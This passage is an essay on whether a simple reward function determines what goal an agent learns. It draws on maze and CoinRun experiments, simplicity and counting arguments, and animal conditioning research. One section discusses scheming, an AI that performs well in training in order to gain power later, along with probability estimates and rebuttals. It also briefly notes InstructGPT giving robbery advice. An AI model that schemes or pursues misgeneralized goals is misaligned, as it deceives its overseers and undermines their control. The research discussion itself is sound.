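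This condition doesn't include the length of the reward function. The theorem covers only what could happen, since it makes no assumption about which of the good-enough policies training tends to find. To study which ones it finds, the researchers ran experiments in three small maze games, each with a reward of +1 for the cheese or for each chest. They varied the share of informative levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

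In the first game, the cheese was usually in the corner. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, produced mice that ran to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in the keys and chests game. In the remaining game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and it was enough for about 1% of the levels to have the cheese away from the dish, even though the researchers had favored the dish by marking its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. The two cheese games have the same reward function, +1 for reaching the cheese. A forecaster who knew the reward function, and knew that 1% of the levels had the cheese away from its usual place, would still need to know whether that place was a corner or a dish to predict the mouse's goal.

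Training beyond the usual 200 million steps helped a little. When 1 in 1,000 levels was informative, the mouse in the dish game gradually learned to go for the cheese during the extra steps. When informative levels were rarer, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than the better methods did after 200 million.

Those better methods choose levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets there. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. If the mouse runs to the corner, its regret is high wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary supplies more of those levels until the mouse changes its behaviour. The paper proves that an agent trained to within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret will fall at most ε short of the optimum on any mix of the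 available levels. This guarantee assumes that the designer can produce the informative levels and that the reward function is right in them.

When the cheese was outside the corner in 1% of levels, every regret-based method produced mice that went for the cheese, while ordinary training produced mice that went for the corner. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and was given their exact regret, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of levels that distinguished the two goals that the researchers tried. But regret usually has to be estimated from play, and in the keys and chests game the estimates were so poor that the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

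The researchers also tried an adversary that looked for levels with a low return instead of high regret. The easiest way to find a low-return level is to pick one that is impossible to solve. In the corner game, for most mixes of levels, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels this adversary collected, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. The reward function never changed, so the choice of training levels determined whether the mouse went for the cheese, went for the corner or could do neither.

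### Why the length of the reward function is the wrong measure

In CoinRun, one reward function could give 10 for touching the coin, and another could give 10 for reaching the right-hand end. As long as the coin is always at that end, both functions give the same reward at the same moments. The reward affects the network only through the size of the updates, so two training runs with the same seed would produce the same network. Someone who read the first function might predict that the agent would go for coins, and someone who read the second might predict that it would go right. They would be predicting the behaviour of the same network, so they couldn't both be correct about a level where the coin is somewhere else.

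Making the reward function more detailed doesn't help by itself. A designer could add a penalty for running past a coin. If every coin in training were against the end wall, no agent would ever receive the penalty, so the longer reward function would produce the same network as the short one. The penalty matters only when some training levels have a coin that an agent can run past, and in those levels the original reward function already favours agents that stop for the coin.

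Training therefore leaves open every goal that earns the reward in nearly all the levels. "Go right" earns it in every level with the coin at the end, but fails to in many of the levels with the coin elsewhere. The number of goals left open depends on which features of the environment varied separately from the reward. In the experiments above, the features that didn't vary enough included a location, a wall, the ratio of keys to chests and the presence of monsters. None of these features appears in the reward function, so a designer who wanted to count them would have to study the levels.

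No one can count all the goals that fit the training levels, because it is always possible to invent more. In practice, only the goals that the network is at all likely to learn matter. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training and diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak, since almost any realistic task meets them. Whether an agent then learns the proxy depends mostly on its inductive bias, including whatever makes "go right" easier to learn than "get the coin".

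Sometimes a simple reward function lacks very little of the information needed to single out one goal. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that compared the original CoinRun levels with unlabelled images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved. The algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which amounted to "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". Both agreed with every reward the agent had ever received, so the original reward function could not distinguish between them. A person can choose between them by picking the right one of two pictures, which supplies a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the changed levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Armstrong and one of his four co-authors work for the company that owns the method, and the team tried it on only one game.

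A simple reward function may have a more modest advantage: if the reward depends on a single object, a designer can fairly easily think of levels that separate this object from its usual surroundings. Shah and colleagues did this for CoinRun by placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. On the *Goal Misgeneralization* website, they show that an agent trained on these levels goes for the coin wherever it is, including in parts of the level where it never appeared before. But the designer has to think of the right feature to vary, and the reward function doesn't list the candidates. Few people would have guessed that it mattered whether a yellow line appeared in the red grid or the green one.

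### Whether small networks are a fair test

A natural objection is that these networks are small and were trained from scratch. The CoinRun agent had seen coins only in its game, and nothing in its training required it to tell a coin from the scenery. On this view, it lacked the concept of a coin, so it could not have chosen between the right goal and the wrong one. A large language model has already learned what coins are and what people use them for, so it might understand what the reward is about.

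Some evidence supports the first half of this. The critic's estimates in CoinRun barely responded to the coin, as expected if the network had never learned to detect it. However, the same kind of network learned to go for coins when 2% of the levels had them in random places. This kind of network could therefore learn to recognize coins, but training on the original levels didn't require it to.

Other agents could recognize the rewarded object. The agent in the keys and chests game opened chests, and the one in Monster Gridworld collected apples. They failed because they gave too much weight to something else that had been useful in training. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres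 in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too. This failure was unintended, unlike those in the gridworlds.

To test a large model, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a speaker asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they then gave Gopher an expression with no unknowns, it asked a needless question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you need" and "always ask something first". Gopher had surely seen the number 6 before, but its knowledge of arithmetic didn't settle which rule it would follow. Because Gopher learned this from examples in its prompt and received no reward, the case shows that ambiguity can mislead a large model, but not what reward training would do to one.

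Prior knowledge could make a model's goal easier or harder to predict. A model that already has the concept of a coin may be more likely to learn the goal "get the coin", as the designer intended. But it also has concepts of graders, approval buttons and test scores, all of which may accompany the reward, so there are more goals it could learn. We can't determine which effect is stronger from experiments on networks that lack these concepts.

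Small games have the advantage that everyone can see what reward the function would give in any situation. With larger systems this can be unclear. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would advise users on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues asked its developers whether the raters would have marked such an answer down. The developers guessed that some would have and some wouldn't, so it is hard to say whether the model had learned the wrong goal or the raters had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

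Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that language models trained with different seeds have also differed on a test of gender bias, with visible outliers. They expect goals in large models to vary in the same way, but they consider it infeasible to check, because that would mean training a frontier model hundreds of times. A developer who trains such a model once has no direct way to tell whether it is typical or an outlier like Agent-439.

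## Whether training settles on the simplest goal that fits

Several goals usually fit even a simple reward function, so a forecaster needs a rule for which one training will produce. The rule in Premise 2 is that training produces the simplest one. People usually argue for this rule by comparing how many settings of a network's parameters would produce each goal.

### The argument from parameter volume

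*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post, illustrates the argument with a network of three parameters. Every setting of the three is a point in a three-dimensional space. If a goal fixes only one parameter, the settings that produce it form a surface, and if it fixes two, they form a line. A training algorithm searching this space is more likely to run into the surface than the line. The same should hold for a network with millions of parameters. A goal that fixes fewer of them fills more of the space of solutions, so training is more likely to end there.

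Goals can differ enormously in how much of the parameter space they take up. Suppose that each parameter a goal depends on must fall within a particular tenth of its range. A goal that depends on 10 parameters then takes up one part in 10¹⁰ of the space, while a goal that depends on 20 takes up one part in 10²⁰, which is ten billion times smaller.

The post applies this to CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. "Go to the end of the level" should need fewer neurons than "pick up the coin and go to the end", and "collect shields and apples" should need fewer than a goal that includes shields only until the monsters are gone. In both games, the agent behaved as if it had learned the goal ranked as simpler. But the post ranked the goals after the results were known, and in CoinRun the ranking depends on which goal is compared with going to the end. A goal with two parts will naturally seem more complex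 than one of its parts. The designer's goal was just to get the coin, and we can't tell from the wording whether a network needs more parameters for that than for going to the end.

Parameters encode a policy, which can be complex even when the goal is simple, as in chess. The post assumes that simple goals generally allow simple policies.

### Compression and a general problem-solver

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used the same argument to predict what form an agent's motivation would take. Turner had guessed that an agent trained with a smile button would acquire many separate motivations, each active in its own situations. Wentworth replied that training selects for compactness as well as reward. An agent that faces many kinds of problems could store a separate rule for each, but it would need fewer parameters for a few compact goals and one general problem-solver, which takes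 a goal and works out how to reach it. He suggested, as a rough estimate, that a few dozen simple proxies generate human values and that an AI would probably have even fewer.

This argument is a reason to expect a simple goal, but it does not show which one. Wentworth himself wrote that the agent would not necessarily pursue button presses or smiles, because other goals could be just as simple and correlate almost perfectly with the reward.

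Others in the exchange doubted that a problem-solver is compact in the relevant sense. A short computer program can search for a good plan by repeating a few instructions many times. Turner pointed out that a single pass through a network contains no loops, so each repetition needs its own layers. A search that takes ten lines of code might therefore take up a large part of the network. One participant, who had at first agreed with Wentworth, later concluded that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce error, probably isn't biased toward short programs. Another thought that gradient descent favours broad regions of parameter space, and that these tend to contain assorted bundles of heuristics. Wentworth answered that the problem-solver he had in mind could include shortcuts and stored solutions, as long as it was general.

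Compactness might not lead to a single fixed goal either. One participant argued that a network could contain a compact mechanism that takes in the current situation and outputs a goal, just as a planner is a compact way to produce many plans. For example, a person who wants to win tries to checkmate in chess and to score in football. Another participant thought this was only a matter of wording, since we could call winning the real goal. But a forecaster would still need to predict what the mechanism would output in an unfamiliar situation, and knowing that it is compact isn't enough to do that.

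Another objection is that which goal a network learns first may matter more than which goal has the most volume in the end. A comment on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* recommends this focus, which it describes as "kinetics rather than energetics". If the coin agent learns early to run right, it reaches nearly every coin, and hardly any errors remain that could teach it to look for coins. A participant in the exchange with Turner described this as friction, meaning that once a heuristic works well enough, the agent is slow to replace it with an untested one that is only slightly better. Training might then never reach the region with the largest volume.

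### Counting arguments about schemers

The volume argument can be used to predict scheming in an agent that understands how its developers train it. In his report on scheming, Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, whereas other kinds of agents need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the agents that score well, so according to the *counting argument*, training should produce a schemer, other things equal.

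The simplicity version adds that if any long-term goal is enough, training can select the simplest one. If so, the network would acquire the simplest long-term goal available, whatever the reward function rewarded, so premise 2 would undermine the claim it is supposed to support.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser argument, that scheming deserves to be taken seriously because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed AIs trained by standard methods. He expects simplicity to contribute little to that probability. In a rough calculation, he assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. One such concept then takes up at most a millionth of the model's capacity. A schemer might save that much by having a simpler goal,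 but it also has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. If this takes 10 of the 10,000 steps available for each input, it uses 0.1% of the computation. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of this extra reasoning outweighs the saving from a simpler goal, though he calls the calculation a toy.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is 19,999 to the power 99,999,008. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers on new pairs, yet networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat each possible function, or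 each possible goal, as equally likely. They think the version of the argument based on simplicity is no better. Like Carlsmith, they warn that "simple" can be just another word for "likely". If it instead refers to the actual biases of networks, people have to study those biases, and Belrose and Pope think the evidence so far points away from scheming. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

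Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that one should count parameter settings instead of functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. Byrnes added that counting and simplicity are the same argument, because more strings begin with a short description than with a long one. Among all 20-bit strings, 1,024 begin with a given 10-bit description and only 32 begin with a given 15-bit description.

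Weighting goals by simplicity repairs the counting argument but makes it depend on knowing how much weight each goal gets. A reader of Belrose and Pope asked what counting contributes once the weights are needed, and gave the example of CoinRun agents trained with a few misplaced coins. A vast number of strange goals would have fitted their training levels, but the agents learned the intended one.

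*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. This probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone describes the procedure. In the comments below the post, one reader argued that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any reasonable procedure. The author answered with an analogy from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection made legs common anyway.

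### Experiments on simplicity in trained networks

Experiments show that networks favour simple functions. In one, described in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks could classify data by either of two features. One feature required a single threshold, and the other required dividing the values into three bands. The networks relied on the feature that needed one threshold, even when it separated the two classes by a smaller margin. Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, typically learn how a few inputs interact before they learn how larger groups do, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that this bias can prevent transformers from learning some noisy data sets, which researchers can construct from true-or-false rules that involve only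 a few inputs.

Whether volume explains this bias is less clear. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured the volume of parameter space that behaves almost exactly like a given trained network. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the chance of a random draw landing in that region was about one in a number with 360 million zeros. They also compared two image classifiers, one trained normally and one "poisoned" by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalized worse and its region was smaller, as expected if volume explains the bias. Even so, they think real training probably does not pick solutions strictly in proportion to their volume.

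Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested how far volume alone can account for good generalization. They used small networks whose parameters could only be +1 or −1. Among all the settings that classified every training image correctly, they estimated which accuracy on new images was the most common. They then compared it with the accuracy that gradient descent achieved. These are their results for one network on handwritten digits:

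| Training images | Most common accuracy among solutions | Accuracy with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

In most of the tests, the difference between gradient descent's solutions and typical ones shrank as the data grew. With little data, its solutions were far from typical, so gradient descent must have a bias that volume doesn't capture. If agents are similar, volume would predict their goals least reliably when the training levels rule out the fewest goals.

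The best evidence that simplicity can support a forecast comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. For a rule p and N training examples, the total cost is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description. The second term is the cost of whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose that a rule based on colour costs 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per image, and a rule based on shape costs 1,000 bits plus 0.2 bits per image. The colour rule is cheaper up to 3,000 images, and the shape rule is cheaper after that.

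Marty and colleagues measured L(p) by training a network on data in which only one feature predicted the label, then adding up the extra errors the network made before it learned that feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. In the main task, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark on the image also gave clues to the answer. The researchers varied how reliable the clues were and how many watermark patterns a network would have to memorize. For each version, they calculated how many examples it should take before networks switched from one feature to another. The calculated and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

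The networks didn't always end up with the simplest feature. In one set of experiments, they first relied on the digit's shape, then switched to the watermark, which was harder to learn but predicted the label better. If two goals always earn the same reward, however, the second term is the same for both, and training should settle on the simpler one however long it lasts. If a few levels have the coin in an unusual place, each adds to the description length of "go right", and after enough such levels "get the coin" has the shorter description. This explanation fits the CoinRun results, although Marty and colleagues studied classifiers, not agents.

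### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A tester who has only an agent's behaviour faces the different problem of finding the goal that explains it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest goal that fits doesn't solve this problem, even if the tester knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

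They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and accounts for any mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any planner p, they define a negated planner −p, which treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Take an agent that wants coins but is short-sighted. Its R gives 1 for taking a coin and 0 for walking past. Its planner picks the action with the higher score but ignores coins more than five steps away, so the agent takes nearby coins and misses distant ones. Now negate both parts. −R gives −1 for taking a coin and 0 for walking past, and −p picks the action with the *lower* score, again ignoring distant coins. Since −1 is lower than 0, this agent also takes nearby coins and misses distant ones. In general,

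(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

An agent that wants coins and is fairly good at getting them behaves the same in every situation as an agent that hates coins and is terrible at avoiding them, so no behavioural test can separate the two descriptions. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one description into a program for the other, so their complexity is nearly the same in any reasonable programming language.

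Some absurd explanations are simpler still. The agent might want nothing and have a planner that outputs the same policy for every reward function. Or it might be perfectly rational and want only to take whatever action it does take. Both explanations are little longer than a description of the policy, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is longer. It would have to explain, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number changes people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine.

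A critic replied that the shortest description of a person's policy may be a realistic planner applied to realistic wants, in which case a search for short explanations would find the realistic one first. This may rule out the absurd explanations, but negating both the planner and the wants still gives an explanation about as short as the original.

The choice between the two pairs makes no difference when predicting behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes between predicting people and learning their preferences in order to satisfy them, and the theorem is about the second. The choice would matter if a developer gave the inferred reward function to a better planner. With R, the new agent would also collect distant coins, and with −R it would avoid coins altogether. To choose between R and −R, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption,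 such as that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Defining a learned goal as what an agent *competently* steers toward already includes this assumption.

### Forecasting with simplicity

The measurements by Marty and colleagues suggest how a forecaster could use premise 2 before a test. In the coin game, she could train one group of agents on levels where only the coin predicts reward and a second group on levels where only the end wall does. If the second group learned faster, she would forecast that agents trained on the original levels would go for the wall. This method would support only the weaker claim, because she would need the learner, the levels and a list of candidate goals as well as the reward function.

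Without such measurements, simplicity mostly explains results we already know. When a mouse runs to the corner, we can say that a location is simpler than an object. If it had gone for the cheese, we could have said that one object is simpler than a rule about the layout of the maze. Even a measurement might not help with the agents that looked for a yellow line, because the red and green values in the image seem equally simple to use.

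A network's earlier training also changes what is simple for it. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned much of the structure in its data, so it can pick up complex features from fewer examples. Carlsmith similarly argues that a model that already understands honesty, reward and its designer's intentions needs few extra parameters to aim at any of them. If these goals differ so little in simplicity, premise 2 gives a forecaster little help with large models, and the goal a model ends up with could depend more on the order in which it learns things or on which features it picks up most readily.

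## What animals learn from simple rewards

What animals learn also depends on the order in which they encounter things and how easily they pick up different features. Psychologists and trainers have rewarded animals with food for over a century, often under a rule as short as the one in the coin game: if the animal makes a certain response, it gets food. Their results bear on premise 3, that a simple reward leads different learners, with different histories, to the same goal.

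Many of these experiments test which feature of a situation controls an animal's behaviour, meaning that the behaviour changes when the feature does. This is slightly different from testing what the animal's goal is. A pigeon that pecks at a red disc is presumably after grain, and it uses the colour to judge when pecking will produce grain. But the experiments separate features that went together in training, and testers used the same method on the coin agent.

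### Reynolds's two pigeons

The psychologist George Reynolds published the classic experiment of this kind in 1961. *La atención en el pichón después de 50años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes the procedure. Two pigeons each had a disc to peck. For three minutes at a time, the disc showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecking brought food at irregular intervals, averaging once every three minutes. For another three minutes, it showed a white circle on a green background, and pecking brought nothing. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped giving food and showed the birds each part separately, first the triangle and the circle on black, then plain red and plain green.

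One pigeon pecked more at the triangle and the other more at the red. Both pecked little at the circle and the green, so both had learned to tell the rewarded display from the other one. The bird that followed colour did not peck at either shape shown alone. The birds had received the same kind of training under the same reward rule, and Reynolds gave no experimental explanation for the difference. The difference contradicts premise 3, although two birds can't show how common each outcome is.

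Later experiments suggest that the outcomes are not equally common. Vila and Monroy describe three teams that repeated Reynolds's training with other pigeons between 1970 and 1979. In all three, colour had more influence than shape. Colour seems to have greater *salience* for pigeons, meaning they learn about it more readily than other features that predict reward equally well.

If salience decides which feature an animal follows, making features equally salient should stop any one from dominating. Lea, Pothos and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination*, using striped discs that differed in hue, stripe angle and stripe spacing. They first trained pigeons on each feature separately and adjusted the differences until the birds learned about all three at roughly the same rate. In later tests, all three features influenced the birds' choices,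 and no single feature consistently dominated across birds. In another experiment, the discs differed in hue and diameter, and every pigeon used both features even though either one would have been enough to earn all the food.

A simple reward doesn't always lead pigeons to learn different things, as it did with Reynolds's two. Lea and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that pigeons commonly use several features when they need them all to earn the most food. In one such task, all nine pigeons learned to pick out a single pattern from sixteen that varied in shape, size, brightness and the angle of a line. When one feature is enough, some birds rely on it alone. This resembles CoinRun, where the agent didn't need to look for coins until some training levels had them in unusual places. But pigeons sometimes never learn to use a feature they need, and they don't always follow the feature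 that best predicts food.

Pigeons may also rely on several features to different degrees. *Focused and distributed* (2026) describes a task in which one feature of each picture always indicated the right category, while several others did so only most of the time. The birds reached 90% accuracy. When only the fully reliable feature remained, their accuracy fell to 80%, so they must have been using the weaker features as well. Testing only the reliable feature against the others would have shown which the birds preferred, but not that they used both.

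Vila and Monroy showed that a small change to a task can switch which of two features people rely on more. They asked students to escape from a virtual Maya temple by finding a hidden spot inside a triangle. Both the triangle's right angle and a purple symbol next to it marked the spot. When they tested each clue separately, all four participants relied more on the symbol. In a second experiment they changed the colour of the symbols, and participants relied more on the angle. The reward for finding the spot was escape from the temple in both experiments.

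### Features that an animal learned but did not use

Reynolds's second pigeon ignored the triangle. It might have learned nothing about the triangle, or it might have learned that the triangle went with food but still not pecked at it when the red was missing. A test without food can't distinguish between these explanations.

Donald Wilkie and Michael Masson addressed this problem in 1976 by re-evaluating Reynolds's experiment. According to Vila and Monroy, they first found that colour controlled the birds' pecking more than shape, as expected from Reynolds's method. They then retrained the birds with colour and shape separated, this time with food available, and compared how quickly the birds learned. The earlier training should not have helped a bird learn about a feature it had ignored. Wilkie and Masson found that both features could control the pecking, and concluded that a bird's failure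 to respond to a feature is poor evidence that the bird ignored it.

Another of the three teams, Kendall and Mills, reached a similar result in a different way. Their pigeons pecked mostly at the colour, but they pecked less when the experimenters placed the unrewarded shape on top of the rewarded colour. So the birds knew something about the shape, though testing the shape alone would hardly have revealed it.

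Animals don't always learn about the feature they ignore, however. In *Spatial Overshadowing in Pigeons*, Wong, Leising and Blaisdell trained pigeons to find a hidden target on a touchscreen using two landmarks, one near the target and one farther away. Afterwards, the birds had trouble using the distant landmark to find the target, which Wong and colleagues attribute to a failure to learn about it. Animals appear to learn about the ignored feature in some cases and not in others, so an experimenter has to check which has happened.

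For premise 3, this means two learners' knowledge can be more alike than their behavior. A tester could adapt Wilkie and Masson's test to the coin agent by retraining it on levels where only the coin predicts reward, then comparing its learning speed with that of a similar agent whose earlier levels had no coins. If the coin agent learned much faster, it had probably picked up something about coins while running to the wall. Its learned goal would still be the wall, but modest further training might change it, which would be useful for a forecaster to know.

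### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Why would an animal learn less about one feature because another is present? Some older theories of conditioning could not explain this, because they assumed that each feature gains strength independently of whatever accompanies it. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule under which the features compete:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of a cue, which is roughly how much the animal expects the reward when it meets that cue, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. The cue's salience is α, and the reward's learning rate is β. The most strength the reward can support is λ, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present on that trial. The term in brackets is therefore the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal expected, so no cue gains strength if the animal already expects the whole reward.

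Suppose a tone and a light are equally salient, with αβ = 0.2 for each and λ = 1. An animal hears the tone alone before each of ten meals. The first trial raises the tone's strength from 0 to 0.2, and the second adds 0.2 × 0.8, for a total of 0.36. After ten trials the strength is 0.89. The experimenter then adds the light, so that both cues come on together before each of the next ten meals. Only 0.11 of the reward is still unexpected, so the two cues can gain at most 0.11 in strength between them.

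A second animal gets ten meals, with the tone and light presented together from the start. Neither cue has any strength at first, so the two come to share nearly all of λ.

| Training | Strength of tone | Strength of light |
|---|---|---|
| Tone alone 10 times, then both together 10 times | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both together 10 times | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both animals have seen the light ten times, and food followed every time. Yet by this rule the second animal should respond to the light about ten times as strongly as the first. Psychologists call the effect *blocking*, because what the animal already knows about the tone blocks learning about the light.

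The rule also covers differences in salience. If αβ is 0.3 for red and 0.1 for a triangle, red gains three times as much strength as the triangle on every trial, and after long training their strengths approach 0.75 and 0.25. This fits the general preference for colour, but it explains Reynolds's two birds only if red was more salient for one and the triangle for the other. The rule also predicts that the weaker cue keeps some strength, which agrees better with Wilkie and Masson's result than with the idea that each bird attended to only one feature.

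### How reliable blocking is

Leon Kamin discovered blocking in the late 1960s, in rats that pressed a bar for food. He presented signals before a shock and measured how much each signal disrupted the pressing. If rats had already learned that one signal predicted the shock, they learned little about a second signal added to it. Rats trained with both signals together from the start did respond to the second. The Rescorla–Wagner rule became famous partly because it explained this result.

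In 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues reported fifteen attempts to produce blocking in rats and mice, using procedures very similar or identical to published ones, and all fifteen failed. They suggested that the effect looks more robust than it is because journals published successes more readily than failures. If blocking were dependable, it would be strong evidence against the part of premise 3 about histories, because the same reward and cues would lead to different learning depending on what came first.

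Results with people are also mixed. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) ran two large online studies in which participants worked on a task about colours while words and shapes happened to go with those colours. They found no blocking, and no sign that a word and a shape presented together interfered with each other. Both effects appeared when they told participants to learn which things went together. Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learn about the blocked cue without trying to, then deliberately disregard it because they know another cue already gives the answer. Blocking in people would then come partly from a decision about which cue to use, as in Wilkie and Masson's account of the pigeons.

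Other experiments show that an animal's history can determine which cue it follows. When a tone and a light come on together, pigeons that press a treadle for food rely on the light, while pigeons that press it to avoid a shock rely on the tone. Experimenters reversed both preferences by first training the birds with the less favoured cue alone. An earlier attempt with pigeons had failed, although the method had worked with rats. Blocking therefore seems real but sensitive to details of procedure that nobody fully understands. A forecaster would be unwise to rely on it for a new species or task without testing it first.

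### Instinctive drift

In all these experiments the animals at least kept doing what earned them food. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for advertising and public exhibitions, found cases where animals stopped doing so. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reviews their 14 years of work with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, most of it successful.

The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins into a metal box. The raccoon readily learned to pick up a coin for food, but once it also had to drop the coin into the box, it had trouble letting go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. This behavior got worse over time, even though it never earned any food.

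Pigs did something similar. The Brelands trained them to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each portion of food. At first the pigs worked quickly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it with its snout, toss it into the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer got enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the habit.

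The pigs got slower even though the reward rule had not changed. Breland and Breland observed that the animals were treating the coins as their species treats food. Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash their prey. They called this effect instinctive drift, meaning that "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". Results also varied within a species. When chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, most learned the task without trouble, but at least 20% dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor.

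This evidence comes from working trainers, who ran no comparison groups and selected their examples from their failures. It still poses a problem for the law of effect, the principle that animals repeat responses that lead to reward. Weiss and Panlilio (2015), in *Hedonics and the selective associations biological constraint on learning*, argue that the raccoons may not refute this law if one considers more of the situation than the parts the experimenter had in mind. To the raccoon, a coin was also an object that regularly appeared just before food.

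*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) develops this explanation. The rubbing and rooting delayed the food, so reward for those actions can't explain them. More plausibly, an animal begins to treat a signal for food somewhat as if it were food, although Staddon and Simmelhag don't find this description completely satisfactory either.

In 1948, B. F. Skinner reported that pigeons develop odd rituals if food arrives every 15 seconds, whatever they do. He thought each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, which would lead different birds to settle on different actions. Staddon and Simmelhag gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and recorded what they did in each second. Early in the interval, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from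 bird to bird. But as the time for food approached, all four eventually came to peck at the wall around the feeder. When two of these birds later had to peck a disc for their food, the general pattern of their behavior hardly changed.

Here the behaviour just before food was highly consistent, even though the reward rule did not require any behaviour. Someone who knew pigeons could have forecast the pecking without knowing the rule, and a naturalist might have predicted which way the pigs and raccoons would drift. Breland and Breland wrote that nothing in their training as behaviourists had prepared them for the drift, and they blamed the assumption that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate. These cases fit the weaker claim, in which the forecaster knows the learner as well as the reward, much better than the strong one.

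### Cues that become attractive

Free food can also make an animal act on the signal that comes before it. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes experiments that Brown and Jenkins published in 1968, in which a disc lit up shortly before grain arrived. The pigeons did not have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the disc within 160 trials, and most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40.

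Reward could still have strengthened the pecking once it had started, since grain often followed. In 1969 Williams and Williams ruled this out as the whole explanation with an experiment in which a peck switched off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Staddon and Simmelhag report that the pigeons kept pecking, although they would have eaten more if they hadn't.

Rats trained with the same food reward can learn to behave differently. In 2011, Shelly Flagel and colleagues studied rats in a cage where a lever slid out for a few seconds and a food pellet then dropped into a tray. Touching the lever had no effect on the food. Some rats, called sign-trackers, ran to the lever and sniffed or gnawed it. Others, called goal-trackers, went to the tray and waited when the lever appeared. Both kinds of rat had learned that the lever predicted food, but it became strongly attractive only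 to the sign-trackers. Sign-trackers will also learn a new response just to make the lever appear.

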